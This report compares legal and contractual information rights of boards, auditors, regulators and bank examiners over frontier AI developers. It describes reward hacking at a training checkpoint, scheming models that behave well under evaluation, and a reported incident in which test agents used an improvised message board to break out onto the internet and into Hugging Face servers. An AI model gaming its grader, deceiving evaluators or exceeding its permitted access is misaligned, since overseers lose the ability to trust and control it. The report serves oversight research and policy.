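# Information rights for overseers of frontier AI developers

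## Who oversees a frontier AI developer and what they depend on management to tell them

An information right is a legal or contractual power to obtain records, test systems or question people without depending on management's goodwill. Company directors, financial auditors and bank supervisors have long held such rights. Overseers of frontier AI developers have fewer of them. These developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, though statutes set their own thresholds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains, and that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products.

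An overseer is a board, auditor, outside evaluator or regulator responsible for checking a company's conduct. Every overseer of an AI developer faces an information asymmetry, meaning that the company knows facts that matter to the overseer's decisions and the overseer does not. Much of this asymmetry involves no wrongdoing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that internal teams have deep knowledge of their own systems and development processes, and it treats outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work and corporate governance. But the managers whose judgment the overseer must check often also decide what the overseer gets to see.

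### The overseers and their decisions

Directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive, and they answer for the company's strategy and risk control. At a frontier developer, they must decide whether management may release a model, keep using it internally or continue a training run, or whether to leave those decisions to management. At some developers, a controlling foundation or a trust with a say in choosing directors sits above the board. Its members must judge whether the board is doing its job, and their information may be even less direct than the directors', because it can pass through management and then the board. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as bodies to which outside evaluators should take serious or unresolved concerns.

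A financial auditor decides whether to sign an opinion that the company's accounts give a fair picture. A safety problem affects that opinion indirectly, when it creates a liability or a large cost, or is something investors need to know about. This can happen quickly. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later reported "great cost and delays to frontier research."

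Outside AI evaluators decide what they are willing to conclude about a model or a company's safeguards, and how confidently. Brundage and colleagues divide this work into verification, which is confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power was used in training, and evaluation, which is measuring or analyzing the properties of a system or the organization that runs it. Evaluators who see non-public information usually do so under a one-off contract, and the developer can strongly influence the timing, the scope and the publication of the result.

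Regulators must decide whether a company falls under a law, whether it has complied, and whether to investigate or penalize it. For a model that a company sells, they can draw on user reports, academic research, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny as well as what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators have none of these outside sources for a model used only inside the company.

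### The facts that sit inside the company

The table lists the main kinds of inside information. In it, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and a sandbox is an isolated environment meant to contain the agent.

| Inside information | Where an overseer would find it | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
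| Unreleased models | Lists of models in internal use, records of computing power | Which systems exist and how capable they are |
| Training runs and checkpoints | Saved copies of the model, training data, reward signals, notes of the developer's interventions | Whether bad behavior arose, and how it went away |
| Evaluation results | Raw scores and transcripts, including unwelcome ones | Whether the published results are the whole set |
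| Monitoring logs | Records of what agents did, what the monitors flagged and who reviewed the flags | Whether safeguards work in daily use |
| Incidents | Alerts, incident reports, decisions by on-call staff | How early the company knew and what it did |
| Security weaknesses | Sandbox settings, access permissions, results of attempted break-ins | Whether a thief could take a model, or an agent could get out |
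| Internal deployment | Task assignments, permissions, tools open to each model | What work the company entrusts to its models |
| Staff dissent | Interviews, messages, reports through internal channels | Whether the people nearest the risk share the official view |

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Kwon and Casper describe internal models that run with fewer safeguards than the public versions, including "helpful-only" variants that comply with any request. Some can read the company's code, write to experimental code and start training runs. The systems least visible from outside may therefore have the fewest restraints. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organization Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), "External deployment is just no longer the important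 barrier for harm."

Some of this secrecy is justified. A description of how a safeguard works can help someone defeat it, and training methods are among a developer's most valuable trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential. They conclude that publication alone cannot show whether a company is safe, and that someone independent has to examine the information that is withheld from the public.

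### How a worrying result fades on its way up

Suppose a researcher reads the reasoning a model wrote out during training and finds that, at a checkpoint halfway through the run, the model had begun to work out how its grader assigns rewards and to aim for the grader's approval instead of the task. This is plausible. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 model in which the share of cases where the model voiced awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training.

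The researcher reports the problem and the team fixes it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes two common fixes. The developer can correct the faulty grader and restart the run from an earlier point, or add training data meant to overwrite the behavior. Either may be reasonable. But repeatedly noticing and correcting such problems also selects among models, and may favor those whose visible reasoning looks clean over those that have stopped aiming for whatever the grader rewards. The final checkpoint may then show no trace of the problem, which has dropped out of the evidence at the first step through work that everyone involved would call responsible.

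Nobody knows how often this conceals a real danger. Apollo is concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo argues that a scheming model escapes detection at the final checkpoint only if both the model chooses well when to misbehave and its developers cannot read its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Apollo thinks scheming is probably much easier to catch earlier in training, but says it is very uncertain about this. It plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the answer.

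The evaluation report comes next, and it covers the model the company intends to release but not the halfway checkpoint. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow what they examine or to sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Apollo describes a subtler pressure to conclude that a failure was easy to diagnose. Researchers can then report that one defective dataset, since corrected, caused a tendency that hundreds of training environments had each slightly encouraged. This can happen without anyone lying, because the researchers had several possible explanations and chose the one that let work continue.

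A senior manager then condenses this report and many others into a few pages for the board. The manager might truthfully write, "The model passed its pre-release evaluations, and the team resolved several training issues," but that gives a director nothing to ask about. If the board meets quarterly, even a fuller account may arrive after the company has started using the model internally.

Regulators receive even less information. Under the laws of California and New York, as Kwon and Casper read them in January 2026, large developers send them confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use but need not send the underlying evaluation data. Each developer also writes its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Daily adjustments that are each too small to report can add up to a substantially different system within a month, with no report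 due until the quarter ends.

Before the Hugging Face break-in, warnings did not get past the lower levels of such a reporting chain. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent use the same message board, and it had also seen agents reach the internet without permission. The main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13, according to Fortune's (2026) account of OpenAI's technical report. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, and three days later it found evidence that its own agents were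 the intruders.

OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. Scattered observations do look more connected in hindsight than they did at the time, but Toner (2026), a former OpenAI director, called it an open secret among AI developers that an incident of this sort was coming. Staff held separate pieces of information that the company had not put together, so an overseer who relied on management alone would not have learned what management itself didn't know.

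### Four sources an overseer can use

An overseer can learn about a developer by reading management's summary, examining the underlying record, questioning staff directly, or running its own test. Charnock and colleagues sort an evaluator's evidence similarly, into documents, personnel and infrastructure, and recommend combining them so that evaluators can check each against the others.

A summary from management takes the least work and may be entirely accurate, but it can include only what management knows and thinks worth including. On July 17, an honest summary from OpenAI would not have identified the company's own agents as the intruders.

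The underlying record includes raw evaluation scores, agent logs, incident tickets and developers' notes on their interventions in a training run. In the invented case above, those notes and the scores from the halfway checkpoint would recover the lost fact. But records have gaps. A company decides what to log, and an overseer who receives an extract has to find out how it was selected.

Staff can explain what the files leave out, such as why a team preferred one repair to another or which result still bothers them. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may informally tell an onsite reviewer things they have not raised with management. How candid staff are depends largely on whether a manager is in the room, so AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for candid one-on-one conversations. Legal protection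 for whistleblowers is a weaker substitute because it helps only when an insider recognizes a problem, understands that it matters to a regulator and accepts the career risk.

An overseer that runs its own tests does not have to take the company's description of a system on trust. It can try to evade a monitor or put its own questions to a model. How much it learns depends on the depth of its access. Black-box access allows it only to send inputs to a model and read the outputs, while white-box access allows it to examine the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values it computes while handling an input). Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) favors adding white-box techniques because they can help explain why a model behaved as it did. The case for them has grown stronger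 as models have learned to recognize tests. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model with that ability could behave well under evaluation and differently in use.

An evaluator with complete white-box access to a finished model would still lack a good deal of information about its risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two reasons. Some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before release, and many risks depend on the company's monitors, its controls and how it usually responds to problems. Studying the model's weights would not tell an evaluator, for example, whether anyone at the company reads the alerts.

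Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. The lower the level, the more the auditor relies on the company's management for information. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out material deception as well as honest error. They place the best current practice at the first level and judge the top two not yet feasible.

### Six questions for comparing legal regimes

Corporate law, bank supervision and AI legislation grant access in very different terms. Six questions make them comparable.

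1. What triggers the right? It may be open at all times, begin with an event such as a release or an incident, or wait for a request. A power that waits for a request presupposes an overseer who knows whom to ask and for what. Kwon and Casper give the example of a bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Officials could demand code, training data and model weights under it, yet a company that kept a powerful model to itself would give them no sign that there was anything to demand.

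2. What does it cover? Rules written for products may stop at products. For a model that stays inside the company, European regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the developer's safety processes, Kwon and Casper found. The detailed report on capabilities and test results falls due when the company places the model on the market.

3. Which of the four sources does it reach? Permission to test a released model does not open the training records, and a right to documents does not put the researcher in the room. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for the systems, data, tools and physical spaces that a company's senior risk assessors have, together with access to staff. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged something close to this in September 2026.

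4. Who chooses what to examine? If the company does, it can steer an inquiry without hiding anything outright. Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators receive whatever further information they request, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and shares that reason with them.

5. Who may learn the result? An evaluator who can report a flaw only to the managers responsible for it has barely changed who holds the information. Brundage and colleagues suggest full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with summarized or redacted versions for everyone else. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have prompt and unfiltered contact with boards, and a time limit on redaction.

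6. What happens if the company refuses or misleads? An evaluator working under a voluntary contract may be able to do little more than walk away and, if the contract permits, explain why in public. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let the developer withdraw first, before any findings appear. A legislature can attach penalties to false statements, but these deter only if somebody is in a position to catch the falsehood, and Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in either the California or the New York law.

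## What directors, shareholders and company auditors may inspect

Company directors have one of the broadest legal rights to information of any overseer. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs what their directors and shareholders may demand to see. That law also protects directors who rely on what officers tell them, which gives directors less reason to inspect records themselves.

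### A director's right to look

Under section 220(d) of the Delaware Code's *Title 8*, any director may examine a company's books, records and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. The director need not suspect wrongdoing. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to order the inspection without a full trial. The company must then prove that the director's purpose is improper. The court can attach conditions to the inspection.

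Judges read a director's right to information broadly. Laster (2023), in *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC*, calls it "essentially unfettered in nature" and includes advice from the company's lawyers in it. Since 1987 Delaware courts have treated a company and its directors as joint clients of those lawyers, so the company normally cannot claim legal privilege against a director over advice given during the director's time on the board. An AI developer could not withhold a review of a safety incident from its directors just because it had asked its lawyers to do the review.

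The right can also extend to informal messages. Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Addresses Directors Rights to Inspect Books and Records of Delaware Corporation* describes a 2019 case brought by John Schnatter, the founder of the Papa John's pizza chain, who wanted records about his own removal as chief executive. The court ordered production of text messages and of emails from other directors' personal accounts. Routine daily exchanges may fall outside the right, according to *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information*, a note by the law firm Morris James on a 2016 case. A director therefore has a stronger claim to the incident log of a particular week than to all communications.

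*Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) shows both the strength of the right and its limits. Jason Taubman Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founding member of its largest shareholder. After that shareholder announced its own candidates for the board, the other directors began meeting in secret to consider the company's options. When Kalisman asked, they told him that nothing was under way. He found out when the company's lawyer gave him one day's notice of a meeting to approve a recapitalization and sent him eleven documents totaling hundreds of pages.

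The court held that the company could not use privilege to withhold its lawyers' earlier advice from Kalisman. Laster explains that a company can limit a director's access to such advice in three ways. It can agree on limits with the director in advance. The board can openly form a committee that excludes the director and takes its own legal advice. Or the company can put the director on notice that their interests conflict, after which the director can no longer expect to share its lawyers on that subject. None of these applied to Kalisman until March 20, 2013, when a committee on which he sat formed a subcommittee without him. He and the shareholder later obtained an injunction that temporarily blocked the deal, according to a later Delaware Court of Chancery opinion.

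A court can also deny a director's request for records if its purpose is improper. Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Denies Inspection Rights to Board Member Seeking to Compete with Company* reports a 2016 ruling against a director who wanted to use the records to compete with the company or harm it. An AI developer could raise the same objection to a director with ties to a rival.

More seriously, directors lose this right when they leave the board. Ira Weiss, a director of the futures exchange FairXchange, opposed a quick sale to the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and wanted to look for alternatives. On December 7, 2021, he formally requested documents about the negotiations. The next day, holders of a majority of the preferred shares removed him from the board, and the company told him that his request was "no longer relevant." The sale closed on February 1, 2022. Two funds that Weiss managed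 won access to the withheld legal material only in March 2023, in a lawsuit over the price of their shares. Delaware shareholders can remove most directors without giving a reason, so controlling shareholders who dislike a director's questions may remove the director before the company answers them.

### Permission to trust

Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, directors who never inspect anything themselves are still "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions and reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection extends to outside experts, but the director must also reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence, and the expert must have been chosen with reasonable care. The text doesn't set these extra conditions for an officer's report.

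Uebler (2020) traces this protection back more than six decades and gives company valuation as an example of a judgment for which directors need expert help. A part-time director could hardly check every valuation, legal opinion and engineering report, and few people would take the job if any error in one could cost them their savings. Delaware also lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty, according to the state's guide to the law.

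Together, these rules make it hard to hold directors liable for trusting a bad report. Directors can still be liable for breaching their duty of loyalty, which Delaware courts have used since the 1990s to require that boards at least arrange to receive information.

### The duty to have a reporting system

The requirement comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Court of Chancery. A board must judge in good faith that the company's information and reporting system is adequate to bring it appropriate information in time. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court tied this requirement to the duty of loyalty. Directors breach that duty if they completely fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

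Shareholders seldom win on either ground. In *Stone*, a bank paid $50 million in fines because employees had not complied with an anti-money-laundering law. The directors escaped liability because the board had a compliance program and received periodic reports on it. Courts ask whether the board tried to set up a reporting system, and largely leave the system's level of detail to the board's business judgment.

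The best-known case of a board that allegedly did not try to monitor its company involves Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. In early 2015, the bacterium listeria spread through its products. Three people died, and the company recalled everything it made and laid off over a third of its workforce. A shareholder sued the directors. *Marchand v. Barnhill, et al* (Strine, 2019) set out the complaint's account of who had known what. Because the directors had asked for dismissal before trial, the court had to draw fair inferences in the shareholder's favor.

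According to that complaint, management had years of warnings. Federal and state inspectors found dripping condensation, open ingredient containers and poor hygiene at the plants from 2009 onward, and the Food and Drug Administration reported some of this directly to the chief executive. The company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. An outside laboratory reported positive samples on January 20 and 24, 2014, but the minutes of the January 29 board meeting contain no mention of them. In September 2014, the vice president of operations told the board that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board met again on February 19, 2015 without discussing listeria, although a swab at the Texas plant tested positive that same day. The board first discussed listeria six days later, after the company began a limited recall.

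The directors argued that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent regular government inspections. The court replied that these informed management rather than the board, which had no food-safety committee, no regular time set aside for the subject and no rule requiring management to pass on important reports. The directors also said that management regularly briefed them on operations. Strine observed that managers do this at nearly every board meeting of any company, and that the duty would mean nothing if such briefings were enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company with essentially one product. The court let the case proceed.

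A frontier AI developer that sells a family of closely related models resembles Blue Bell in this respect, so its directors would find it hard to argue that model safety was a side issue, especially now that laws regulate it. If a court agreed that safety was central to the business, a board with no regular channel for safety information would risk a *Caremark* claim. But the decision requires much less than an outsider might hope. The court did not rule that the directors were liable, and it expressly declined to judge how effective a reporting system has to be.

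### How the two rules work together

Directors' right to inspect is compatible with the protection for reliance, because the right lets them inspect without requiring it, and the protection covers them if they rely on a report instead. The question is whether the law gives directors any incentive to investigate further when a report is reassuring.

The director in the earlier example reads that a model passed its pre-release evaluations and that the team resolved several training issues. Section 220(d) would let the director demand the scores from the halfway checkpoint, and the company would probably have to produce them. *Caremark* does not require the director to make that demand, because the company has a board reporting system that works as designed. Section 141(e) protects a director who relies on the summary in good faith. The director could therefore comply with these rules without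 finding out about the checkpoint.

Delaware courts have upheld this kind of outcome even when managers hid the truth on purpose. In *Desimone v. Barrows* (2007), a precedent Strine cites, managers had falsified the dates of stock options and intentionally kept this from the board's audit committee, and the court dismissed the oversight claim. The dismissal is fair to the deceived directors, but it does not help the next board discover a similar deception.

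Blue Bell's directors had the same inspection right as any others and could have read the laboratory results on any day in 2014, but nothing they had heard gave them a reason to. The right is most useful to a director who already suspects something, while the reliance rule lets directors without suspicions carry on. Morris James attributes the rarity of court cases about directors' access to the breadth of the right, which leaves companies little to argue about. Cases would also be rare if directors seldom asked for access.

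There are good reasons not to go further. The court in *Caremark* warned that directors of a large organization cannot know every detail of its operations, and a law that punished them for failing to check would probably produce a great deal of defensive paperwork. The protection covers only reliance in good faith, so a director who sees a clear warning and ignores it may lose it. This gives directors a strong reason to act on warnings they receive, but hardly any reason to look for more.

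### What shareholders can see

Shareholders have a weaker right, which Delaware narrowed in 2025. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Overview of the DGCL’s Newly-Enacted Safe Harbor Procedures and Books and Records* (2025), the governor signed the new rules on March 25, and they cover demands made after February 17. A shareholder must now make a written demand under oath, in good faith and for a proper purpose. The demand must describe the purpose and the documents with reasonable particularity, and the documents must relate specifically to that purpose. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can go to court. The shareholder must then prove that the purpose is proper, whereas in a director's case the company must prove that it is not.

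The 2025 amendments list nine kinds of document that count as books and records. The most useful for oversight are board and committee minutes and the materials that directors received in connection with their decisions. The list also includes the charter, the bylaws, recent financial statements and questionnaires about directors' independence. If the company lacks certain listed items, such as minutes, a court can order it to produce substitutes. To obtain any other specific record, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the record is necessary and essential. The company may redact unrelated passages and restrict how the shareholder uses the rest.

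Under these rules, a shareholder sees roughly what the board saw, which can be enough to expose a board that was told nothing. The shareholder who sued Blue Bell's directors had first obtained the company's records, and the case centered on the board's minutes, which didn't mention listeria. But that omission was damning only because laboratory reports did mention it. Under the amended law, a shareholder seeking internal test results that never reached the board would have to meet the higher standard of proof, unless a regulator or whistleblower had already made the results available.

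An investor large enough to place someone on the board can avoid most of these obstacles. Laster explains that when a director represents an investor, Delaware law presumes that the two may share information. The opinion's practical reason is that a person has "only one brain" and can't separate what they know as a director from what they know as a fund manager. The company can restrict this sharing by contract, and the director remains liable for any misuse.

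### What financial auditors can demand

British auditors may question a company's staff, a right that Delaware's section 220(d) does not give directors. Section 499 of the UK Companies Act 2006 gives a company's auditor access to its books, accounts and vouchers at all times. The auditor may also require information and explanations from any officer or employee, and from people who held those positions at the time in question. Failing to answer without delay is an offense unless answering was not reasonably practicable, and so is knowingly or recklessly misleading the auditor. An auditor who cannot get the necessary information must say so in the audit report. At American AI developers, though, the section covers only British subsidiaries.

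In the United States, auditors rely more on their power to withhold a clean opinion, because a listed company cannot easily do without one. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies, sets standards that rank evidence by its source. They treat evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they obtain second-hand. Management's written assurances may support other evidence but cannot replace it. An auditor should therefore confirm a company's cash balance with its bank. Outside evidence can also be false, as Wirecard's auditor discovered in 2020 when €1.9 billion in the German payments company's accounts turned out not to exist.

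The same ranking would be difficult to apply to AI safety. A cloud provider may know how much computing power a developer used, but when only the company's staff have used a model, there is often no outside source equivalent to the bank.

American law also gives the board ways to get financial information without relying on management. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's audit committee, which consists of independent directors, appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. It must also have procedures for handling complaints about accounting, including confidential and anonymous ones from employees, who can therefore reach directors without going through the chief financial officer.

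These rules apply to AI developers that list their shares in the United States, but they concern accounting. A researcher's doubts about a training run would fall outside the complaints procedure unless they affected the accounts. California has created a partial equivalent for safety. According to Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, large frontier developers must set up a whistleblower process and share the disclosures and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter, except anyone accused in a disclosure. If an employee comes forward, the information reaches the board even if management would prefer that it didn't.

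### Internal audit

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the profession as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public institutions, with roots in the 1930s. By design, internal auditors have unrestricted access to internal information. They follow a plan that the board approves, so they can look into a subject before anyone complains about it. At Blue Bell, an internal auditor whose plan included food safety might have brought the listeria results to the directors a year earlier.

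The proposal for AI developers has three layers of audits. Model audits would check whether dangerous-capability tests reflect real behavior and whether safeguards withstand attack. System audits would cover access controls, monitoring, incident response and the security of model weights. Governance audits would examine who decides on a release, and with what information. Gomez and colleagues expect governance audits to cost the least and stay current the longest, but warn that they can fail to reflect technical reality. They cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had not patched known vulnerabilities.

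One proposal sorts the information an auditor might need into four kinds: structural (policies and organization charts), procedural (internal reports and designs for controls), operational (staff interviews, incident records and test outputs) and technical (logs, code and monitoring systems). An auditor limited to the first two would mainly be reading descriptions that management had written or approved. The other two would let the auditor check those descriptions, but they are also the most dangerous to leak. The proposal would therefore limit exposure with measures such as tiered access, secure rooms for sensitive material and permissions that expire.

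Timing is also a difficulty. Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major frontier model release roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss about two releases out of three. They suggest reviewing the riskiest areas more often, conducting rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks after an unexpected event, and running continuous automated checks. Each of these takes more time from engineers and safety staff.

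Internal auditors may also be less independent than they appear on an organization chart. They are employees, and outsiders may feel that the company is auditing itself. The people with enough technical knowledge to audit a training run may have helped to design it, so the proposal mentions cooling-off periods. Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is an internal chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists, with the most sensitive material reserved for internal staff. The arrangement is plausible, but the support for it so far comes from experience in banking and other industries. The auditors' access also depends on the board. If directors do not insist on it when a manager objects, the auditors will end up reviewing only the company's policies.

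### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it agreed to terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that preserved the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require safety measures and halt the release of a model. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair may attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the safety information that goes to the company's directors.

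This separation makes the chair more independent of the company but limits the chair's statutory right to inspect the company's records. The Delaware Code extends the director's inspection right to the governing bodies of nonprofits, so a Foundation director can examine the Foundation's records. However, the training logs and incident reports belong to the company. The section on shareholders expressly covers the records of subsidiaries that a corporation controls, but the subsection on directors does not mention them. Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board have the full inspection right there. The committee's chair may need that right most but has to rely on the 2025 terms.

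Those terms give the chair access to information that has already reached the company's board. If the halfway checkpoint never appears in the directors' papers, the chair will not learn of it by observing their meeting. The power to halt a release may matter more in practice, because the committee can withhold approval until it has seen the underlying data. But that leverage is weaker for a model the company uses only internally, since there is no release to halt. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors, and OpenAI's nonprofit board removed the chief executive in 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

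Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less access to the company's records. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Under its published terms, the Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, eventually a majority, and the company must notify it before certain actions that could significantly change the business. Advance notice of a merger, for example, is useful but does not entitle the Trust to inspect anything.

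Section 220(d) gives trustees no access because they are not directors. As a shareholder, the Trust can use the weaker right to board minutes and papers. The directors it elects have the full right and may be its best source of information. The law is less clear on whether they may pass on what they find. The decisions that Laster reviews allowed directors and the investors they represented to share information, but a court would have to decide whether a director elected by a trust with no money at stake represents it in the same sense.

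The documented rights are observation and safety information for OpenAI's committee chair, advance notice for Anthropic's trustees, and the ordinary rights of Delaware directors and shareholders. None of these rights alone would let a committee member or trustee interview a researcher in private, search an agent's logs or run a test on an unreleased model. The committee or the trustees could do these things only under another agreement or with the company's cooperation.

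### The six questions answered

The table compares the rights of a single director, a shareholder and a UK auditor. The board as a whole has broader powers than any of them because Delaware law puts the company's business under the board's direction. A majority of directors could order a new test, summon a researcher or hire an outside evaluator, while a director in the minority can only inspect the records.

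| Question | Delaware director | Delaware shareholder | UK company auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the right? | A request at any time while in office | A written demand under oath for a proper purpose | Nothing; access is open throughout the appointment |
| What does it cover? | Corporate records relevant to the director's role | Nine kinds of document; anything more requires strong proof | Books, accounts, vouchers and explanations needed for the audit |
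| Which sources does it reach? | Management's summaries and the underlying record | Mostly what the board received and recorded | The underlying record and staff |
| Who chooses what to examine? | The director, within limits a court may set | The shareholder, from the statutory list | The auditor |
| Who may learn the result? | Fellow directors and often an investor the director represents | The shareholder, under any confidentiality terms the company reasonably sets | Shareholders, through the audit report |
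| What happens if the company refuses or misleads? | A court can order inspection unless the company proves an improper purpose | A court can order inspection if the shareholder proves a proper purpose | Criminal penalties for individuals and disclosure in the audit report |

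## What bank supervisors may inspect

Bank supervisors examine banks on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. An examination is a supervisor's own inspection of a bank's records, systems and staff, not a review of the reports the bank files. Three federal agencies conduct examinations in the United States: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks; the Federal Reserve; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

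Tarullo, the governor who led the Federal Reserve's supervision work after the 2008 crisis, explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) why rules and filed reports are not enough. Nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so the rules regulate proxies for it, such as how much capital the bank holds. Outsiders cannot easily tell what is on a bank's balance sheet, and a risky line of business can grow quickly. A bank can therefore comply with every rule and still defeat the rules' purpose, and supervisors need inside information to notice.

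### From the first letter to the order to correct

Some weeks before a routine examination, the examiners write to the bank to say what they will review and to request documents, including board minutes, internal audit reports, policies and a list of every loan with its balance, payment status and internal risk grade. The examiners use that list to choose which loan files the bank will supply. They usually choose the largest loans, loans already in trouble and some from the bank's fastest-growing line of business.

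A loan file should contain the borrower's accounts, the payment record and a valuation of the collateral. The examiner uses these to judge whether the borrower can repay, and compares that judgment with the grade the bank gave the loan. After a single disagreement, the bank may only have to set money aside for a likely loss. Several disagreements in the same sample suggest that the bank's grading is unreliable, and the examiner can then ask for more files.

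Examiners also question lending officers, risk managers and internal auditors. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", which is seldom answered in the file.

The same method would work for the researcher's discovery in the earlier example. An examiner inspecting an AI developer would ask for a list of every saved checkpoint and every intervention in the training run, then choose which ones to examine. The list would include the halfway checkpoint if the company had kept it.

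At the end of an examination, examiners rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall rating. They discuss their criticisms with management at an exit meeting and send the board a written report, which gives directors an account of the bank that management did not write.

The Federal Reserve sorts the problems it wants a bank to fix into "matters requiring attention" and the more urgent "matters requiring immediate attention." *The Board’s and Reserve Banks’ Practices for Following Up* (2026), a report by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, describes the next steps. The bank proposes a plan to fix the problem, carries it out and submits evidence. The finding stays open until supervisors accept the fix. If the bank does not fix the problem, supervisors may take enforcement action.

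In the nineteenth century, Tarullo recounts, the Comptroller's main legal power over a national bank that broke the law was to close it. The Comptroller often held back because a closure could leave a town without its source of credit. Congress later gave the banking agencies more moderate penalties. In 1966 it let them issue cease-and-desist orders and remove bank officials, and in 1978 it let them impose fines. An AI regulator that could only ban a model outright would likewise hesitate to act on anything short of a disaster.

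### The American powers

Examiners' main power to inspect national banks dates from 1864. Section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*, lets them make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. Examiners do not have to tie each request to a suspected violation or show a proper purpose, as a shareholder seeking a Delaware company's records must.

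The section also covers a bank's affiliates, as far as examiners need to understand how they affect the bank. Otherwise a bank could keep a problem asset from examiners by moving it to an affiliate. If an affiliate refuses to give information, the bank can be fined up to $5,000 for each day of refusal, which is trivial for a large bank, or lose its charter rights, which would end its business.

A separate law, Section 1820(d) in the U.S. Code (2021), requires a full-scope, on-site examination of every bank with federal deposit insurance at least once every 12 months, even if examiners have no cause for concern. Agencies can extend the interval to 18 months for a well-capitalized bank with less than $3 billion in assets that meets several other conditions, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes the code.

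The largest banks have supervisors assigned to them all year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies, according to the LessWrong essay. These banks file some internal risk reports daily, and reading such reports takes up most of the team's time. Some agencies station staff at the bank and others work mainly from their own offices. According to the essay, this is a practical choice, and the team's long familiarity with one company matters more than where the team works. The Federal Reserve also runs its own stress tests, using its models and the banks' data to estimate losses in a hypothetical recession.

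Even so, the team depends on the bank to organize what it reads. A team of 20 cannot go through all the records of a company with 200,000 employees, and employees who want to keep something out of the records can talk in person. The essay replies that other forms of regulation are even easier to evade. That is true, but a supervisor with a legal right to see everything can still check only selected parts.

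The Bank Service Company Act also lets federal agencies examine work that a bank contracts out, such as bookkeeping or data processing, as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. An equivalent law for AI would let overseers examine the training that cloud companies run for a developer and the tests that contractors perform on its models.

### Britain and the euro area

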